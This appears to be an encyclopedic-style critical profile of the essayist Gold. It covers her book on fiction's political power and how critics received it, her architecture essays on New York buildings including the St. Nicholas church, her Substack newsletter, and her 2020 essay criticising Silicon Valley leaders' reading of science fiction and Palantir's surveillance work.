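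Gold tries to separate influence from action. She writes that the accumulated weight of symbols in stories puts some unmeasurable pressure on the real world, but that the symbols "can't act for us." So a thousand hours of police drama can make viewers more trusting of the police, but that trust has no effect until people vote, sit on juries or approve a budget. This position is reasonable and justifies criticizing the shows without banning them, but it doesn't fit her line about the anti-capitalist novel. If stories can move opinion in favor of the police, they should also be able to move it in the other direction, even if a single novel would have far less influence than a television genre with decades of reruns and a studio's money behind it.

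Her chapter on the Cold War raises the same difficulty. In the mid-twentieth century, the CIA funded writers whose books promoted individualism, self-reliance and capitalism, and Papp came away convinced that Americans still live in the country this propaganda made. That would be an enormous effect for fiction to have. The safer conclusion is that the money influenced which writers had careers and what sort of novel became respectable, since it is much harder to know whether those novels changed their readers' politics.

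Gold distinguishes fascists from people who are merely misinformed by fiction, such as someone who picks up false ideas about detectives from television. She thinks fascists choose to live inside a story and insist that real life follow its plot, which she calls an attempt to turn the world into "one flat and evil dream." On this account, the problem lies in what people want from a story, and a better story wouldn't change that.

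### Soul-making

Her alternative is Oscar Wilde's doctrine of art for art's sake, which she presents as a political position. In the Times essay she wrote that novelists can insist that readers judge their work on its merits, and can tell them to get their values elsewhere and do the "difficult labor of soul-making" themselves. The essay ended with Wilde's statement that books are only well written or badly written. Less than three weeks before publication, she told her newsletter subscribers that she was still obsessing about whether she could have made this part of the argument clearer. The post, called "politics vs aesthetics: the ultimate showdown," appears in Reletter's *Lyta's List*.

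The blog Better Living Through Beowulf replied to Gold's essay on July 3, two days after it appeared and well before Gold's book was out. The blogger had read the essay with some alarm, because the blogger also had a book coming out about literature's power, one that also covered Plato and the book bans, and had reached almost the opposite conclusion. "In fact, soul-making is exactly what fiction does," the blogger wrote. The blogger argued that the Romantic poets taught readers to imagine the lives of chimney sweeps and shepherds, and that later novelists did the same for coal miners, enslaved people and immigrants. Percy Shelley credited the great poets with preparing the way for the end of slavery and the liberation of women, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that a multicultural democracy needs literature to produce informed voters. Even Wilde gives Gold little support, the blogger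 argued, since *The Picture of Dorian Gray* comforted many closeted gay men and the movement for art's sake was itself a protest against capitalism.

The two are closer on private life than they seem. Gold writes that great writing transforms people, "not beyond our own powers and capabilities but into them." A closeted man who knew Wilde's novel almost by heart would be a good example. She mainly denies that a novelist owes anyone this transformation.

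They do disagree about history. Shelley's claim can't be tested, because there is no world without Dante and Milton to compare with this one. *Uncle Tom's Cabin* and *The Clansman*, which both Gold and the blogger discuss, are better evidence. Thomas Dixon's novel *The Clansman* became the film *The Birth of a Nation*, which the revived Ku Klux Klan used to recruit. Organizers still had to found the Klan and enroll its members, as Gold would no doubt say, but the film helped them considerably.

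That example supports the blogger's factual claim but makes the blogger's cause harder to defend. If stories can help to free people, they can also help to terrorize them, and a censor will ask why the state should permit stories that do. Gold's claim that fiction has little power answers the censor only if it is true, and a single well-documented case of harm would damage it. Her other answer, that life is dangerous too and that a world without the risk would be worse, doesn't depend on the evidence, so someone who believes in literature's power could adopt it without giving up that belief.

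### Reviews

Professional critics mostly liked the book. Kirkus's reviewer called it incisive and savvy. Some critics found Gold's modest view of literature's influence new. Maris Kreizman, in a review that Soft Skull Press excerpts, was glad to read that books can't make people bad or good. Bader found the text dense but soundly reasoned.

Readers disagreed most about the book's organization. Steph counted about ten subjects in the first chapter, from book bans and transphobia to the whiteness of publishing. She compared the result to a Twitter thread and complained that Gold often supports a general claim with only one example. Yeliz Merve, a literature student, thought the ideas "immaculate" but hated the structure because Gold kept changing the subject just after saying something important. Petty compared the introduction to a scatterplot but decided by the end that Gold had arranged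 the book that way on purpose. Publishers Weekly's reviewer praised its "rigorous scholarship," which is hard to reconcile with Steph's complaint. Of the 187 people who had rated the book on Goodreads, 134 gave it four or five stars.

A reader named Paula pointed out an inconsistency in Gold's argument. Gold mocks people who worry that others won't understand a book, then judges television and film viewers in much the same way. The Publishers Weekly review lends this some support, as it says Gold ultimately blames bad readers for the supposed harms of fiction. Gold may be right that people see what they want to see in a story, but blaming "bad readers" is another way of worrying about how other people read.

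The most informed objection came from Laura, a Goodreads reviewer and emerging writer who was born in a communist country and otherwise loved the book. She thought Gold's discussion of Marxist fiction was badly researched because it mentioned only Socialist Realism, the official Soviet style. She wrote that artists elsewhere behind the Iron Curtain turned to surrealism to criticize their governments without going to prison.

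## Essays, fiction and newsletter, and writing on technology

Outside Current Affairs, Gold has written mainly for small magazines. According to her author note at Jewish Currents, a left-wing Jewish magazine, she lives in Massachusetts and has written for publications including The New York Times, The Baffler, Protean and New York Review of Architecture.

In "Elves in the Age of Mechanical Reproduction," published in Protean, a leftist magazine that, like Current Affairs, carries no advertising, Gold considers the elves in the folklore and fiction of separate cultures and finds that they mean much more than fantasy. The title adapts that of Walter Benjamin's 1935 essay about what happens to works of art once machines can copy them. Another piece, "Dimestore novels were documentaries," looks at how the language of ghosts and aliens enters everyday life. Protean introduces its writer as a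 "poet and essayist."

The short story "Rebis" is about modern dating, which the magazine calls "thoroughly unmagical." In alchemy, the rebis is a body with a male and a female head, and it stands for the perfect union of opposites.

### New York buildings

Gold's pieces for New York Review of Architecture are more often about the city she lived in. In "Imminently Practical," a short dispatch from September 2023, she covered a local American Institute of Architects competition for sketches of rooms that might relieve contemporary problems. She thought the subtext was that "NY kinda sucks these days." Another piece, apparently called "That's Me in the Corner," is a reported tour of a tiny part of Chinatown whose religious inhabitants get a lot of media attention. The description fits Dimes Square, a few blocks where a fashion for Catholicism among young artists and podcasters attracted reporters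 in the early 2020s.

*Better Living through Pods*, an essay on tiny homes from 2023 or later, opens with Gold reading about the housing market. Her rent keeps going up, but every article seems to call her an idiot for wanting to buy a house. The Wall Street Journal said there had never been a worse time to buy instead of rent, and The Atlantic advised trying again in 2030. She calls the causes "complicated and mostly boring": too few new homes, high mortgage rates and salaries that won't rise enough to cover the difference.

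In *Is This Forever?* (May 2023), Gold reviewed St. Nicholas, a Greek Orthodox church next to the World Trade Center site. The Spanish architect Santiago Calatrava designed it to replace the old St. Nicholas, which the south tower destroyed when it fell on September 11, 2001. The new building is both a parish church and a national shrine, where visitors of any religion or none should be able to mourn.

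Gold is Jewish and loves churches. She cried at Notre Dame in Paris and thought about the people who designed it, most of whom didn't live to see it finished. Calatrava has said that a visit to Notre Dame converted him to architecture, and Gold judges his work by the cathedral's permanence. His buildings tend to wear out. His bridge in Bilbao is dangerously slippery in the rain, and a winery sued him over its leaking roof. The floor of the Oculus, his transit hub, was chipped and cracking after seven years.

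Gold thinks St. Nicholas might last. The interior is tiny and beautiful, and Byzantine-style murals cover the ceiling and much of the walls, leaving little room for Calatrava's usual white swoops. Gold calls this "cheating, just a bit," because the murals and the marble, which is the same kind used in the Parthenon, make a new building feel centuries old. In one mural, a police officer and a firefighter stand awkwardly among saints in robes and sandals. She expects the awkwardness to fade, because in a few hundred years they will all be figures from the past.

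She is harder on St. Nicholas as a memorial. Early press coverage promised a nondenominational bereavement center, but on a visit in February she saw no sign for one and concluded that it might as well not exist. One visit is thin evidence for that, and the quotations on the outside wall, which anyone can read, support her criticism better. One is the verse in John's gospel about sacrificing your life for your friends, and the other comes from an ancient Greek speech praising men who gave their lives for the common good. Gold objects that most of the victims of 9/11 didn't sacrifice themselves for anything. They went to work on an ordinary day and "died senselessly. That's why it's sad." She calls the Greek text the funeral oration "for Pericles," but Pericles gave it to honor Athenian soldiers who had died fighting Sparta, which strengthens her point.

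She prefers the nearby memorial pools, designed by Michael Arad and Peter Walker. Water falls into the footprints of the two towers, and the names of the dead are on the bronze rims, with no message about what they died for.

Gold then makes a more serious accusation, that the church supports the terrorists' own idea of 9/11 as a battle in a holy war. Her evidence is that the church's website calls the dead "martyrs" and describes the building as a symbol of defiance against intolerance and a daughter of Hagia Sophia, the Byzantine cathedral in Istanbul that the Turkish government had recently turned from a museum into a mosque. This goes too far. She thinks the website faults Hagia Sophia "simply because it is a mosque," but a person can object to the conversion without thinking that mosques are intolerant.

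Her better evidence is that, whatever the website meant, the neighborhood got a Christian shrine to religious freedom but no Islamic center. In 2010 organizers announced an Islamic cultural center a few blocks away, on Park Place, modeled on a Jewish community center and open to all New Yorkers. Opponents called it the "ground zero mosque." Someone threw a brick through a window at the home of Daisy Khan, one of the founders, and the project stalled. Gold reports that any construction on the street now is for luxury condos.

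By the end of the essay, Gold asks less of the church. She suggests that because the Oculus doubles as a luxury mall, a warm place to sit for a few minutes without paying may be enough, and that it may be too much to ask a church to be more than beautiful. This is close to the defense of art for art's sake in *Dangerous Fictions*, but that defense works less well for a memorial whose builders carved their values on the wall than for a novel, whose author can tell readers to get their values elsewhere.

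### Lyta's List

Gold's Substack newsletter, Lyta's List, offers "reviews, recommendations, rants, and pet pics." In late 2024, Reletter counted 134 issues. The most popular recent issue was "publishing is a fake industry," which she posted shortly before *Dangerous Fictions* came out. It begins with the arrival of the first box of copies, which is supposed to be exciting for a new author, but Gold was dealing with "cascading personal and family crises" and found it hard to be excited.

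Gold attacked publishers at an awkward time, just before a book tour, but the post drew 177 reactions, more than six times as many as any of the next three. She later told subscribers that she didn't think her condemnation of the industry was especially groundbreaking, but that it seemed to have "struck a nerve" and had brought her many new readers.

In a later post, "hierarchy, misogyny, and the abyss," she discusses Maureen Ryan's *Burn It Down* (2023), an investigation of abuse and complicity in Hollywood. She calls the subject infuriating and the book meticulous. Both posts are about the industries that produce stories. In *Dangerous Fictions*, she complains that this subject gets lost when people argue about the characters.

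### Silicon Valley's science fiction

The only essay by Gold on the technology industry that turned up in searches is *The Fake Nerd Boys of Silicon Valley*, published in Current Affairs in July 2020. She wrote it in Queens during the first months of Covid, when she wanted to wake up believing in the future, or at least in one that wasn't a complete nightmare. No essay by her on artificial intelligence turned up, though she may have discussed the subject in her newsletter or on a podcast.

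Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, complained in 2011 that science fiction had collapsed. In 1970, he said, the stories were about walking on the moon with a robot friend, and by 2008 they were about fanatics who ran the galaxy. Gold agrees that the future has been a disappointment and that recent science fiction leans toward dystopia. But she thinks Silicon Valley's leaders also have poor imaginations, and would know better if they had paid attention to the books and films they claim to love.

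Their main idea for the future was to leave. Thiel had favored new countries at sea, Jeff Bezos wanted colonies on the moon or in orbit, and Elon Musk wanted to settle Mars. During the pandemic, in spring 2020, Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, planned to send workers from Washington State to Texas to launch a vehicle designed to give rich tourists a few minutes of weightlessness. When workers objected, an executive suggested that they ask themselves whether they were "acting as a toxin in the organization." Gold also quotes the journalist Keith A. Spencer on what life would be like for housekeepers at a Mars resort, whose employer would control their oxygen and who would have no government to complain to.

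Spencer's point holds even if the rockets work. Gold doubted they would amount to much and wrote that nothing the companies were doing seemed remotely revolutionary. That was a poor judgment even in 2020, because Musk's SpaceX had been reusing its boosters since 2017 and had carried two NASA astronauts to the space station that May.

Gold is better when she writes about the stories themselves. In 2017 the columnist Stephen Carter wrote that Musk's plans reminded him of a Philip K. Dick story that opens with a man who wakes up and wants Mars. Carter remembered the first line from high school but had apparently forgotten the rest. Gold reread the story. The man is a badly paid employee who can't afford the trip, so he tries to buy a false memory of having gone there as a secret agent. He turns out to have really been an agent who went to Mars to assassinate someone, and his employers erased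 his memory of it, leaving only his longing for Mars.

Thiel once told The New York Times that he prefers *Star Wars* to *Star Trek*. He said *Star Trek* is communist because it has a machine that makes anything people need, while the whole plot of *Star Wars* comes from the money that the smuggler Han Solo owes. Gold replies that the first film opens with an empire chasing rebels who have stolen its secrets, and that Solo's debt is minor. Thiel has a small point, since Solo agrees to carry the heroes because he needs the cash. But the films don't present the debt favorably. Solo's creditor hangs him on a wall as a trophy and is later strangled by one of his own slaves.

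Gold argues more broadly that capitalist utopias aren't believable. The obvious exception is Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, a favorite of both Thiel and Musk, in which the talented withdraw to a hidden valley called Galt's Gulch. Gold answers that the valley depends on wealth produced by people who are still outside in a collapsing country. When admirers tried to build a real Galt's Gulch in Chile, buyers lost thousands of dollars on plots that weren't for sale. Gold thinks such fraud naturally follows when a community is based entirely on transactions. One swindle can't prove that, and plenty of communes based on sharing have failed too. Her reading of the novel is more convincing, because a paradise closed to most people is a strange model for society.

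Gold quotes the journalist George Packer to show that Thiel doesn't mind such an arrangement. Packer imagined Thiel's ideal future as one in which a few thousand Americans own self-driving cars and live to 150, while millions of others lose their jobs to computers much smarter than they are and die at 60. Gold uses the passage as evidence about Thiel's attitude to equality and doesn't discuss whether such computers are likely.

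Gold predicted that Silicon Valley's next fantasy would be "neo-feudalism," which she said was easy to foresee because it had already begun. She pointed to Curtis Yarvin, a blogger who wrote against democracy under the name Mencius Moldbug and whose ventures Peter Thiel had funded. Thiel had written in 2009 that he no longer believed "freedom and democracy are compatible." Gold drew much of this from Corey Pein's earlier reporting in The Baffler, but she was right to take Yarvin seriously when he still looked like an internet crank. J. D. Vance, whose 2022 Senate campaign Thiel helped fund, has cited Yarvin's ideas and became vice president in 2025.

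Gold's most damaging example is Palantir, one of at least five companies Thiel has named after people, places and objects in J. R. R. Tolkien's fiction. A palantír is a seeing-stone that shows things far away, and in *The Lord of the Rings* almost anyone who looks into one risks falling under the control of the villain Sauron, who has a stone of his own. Gold thinks this is an odd name for a surveillance company unless the company intends the comparison. A Tolkien fan could reply that elves made the stones and good kings used them for centuries to guard their realms, so the danger depends on who uses them.

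The company's record doesn't support that defense. Palantir supplied police in Los Angeles and New Orleans with tools to predict who might commit crimes. It also helped US immigration authorities build profiles of children who had crossed the border and of their relatives, and agents arrested undocumented family members who came forward to collect a child. Employees reportedly begged the chief executive, Alex Karp, to end the contract. Karp refused, telling them that the company's work helped stop drugs, not separate families. Gold calls this a lie, citing internal documents.

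Gold wrote in 2020 that technology executives might find the answers "right on the page" if they looked more closely at their favorite stories. By the time she wrote *Dangerous Fictions*, she was much more doubtful that fiction improves its readers, and Palantir is a good reason for that doubt. Karp kept the contract even though he loves Tolkien enough to call the company's office the Shire, after the hobbits' peaceful home.
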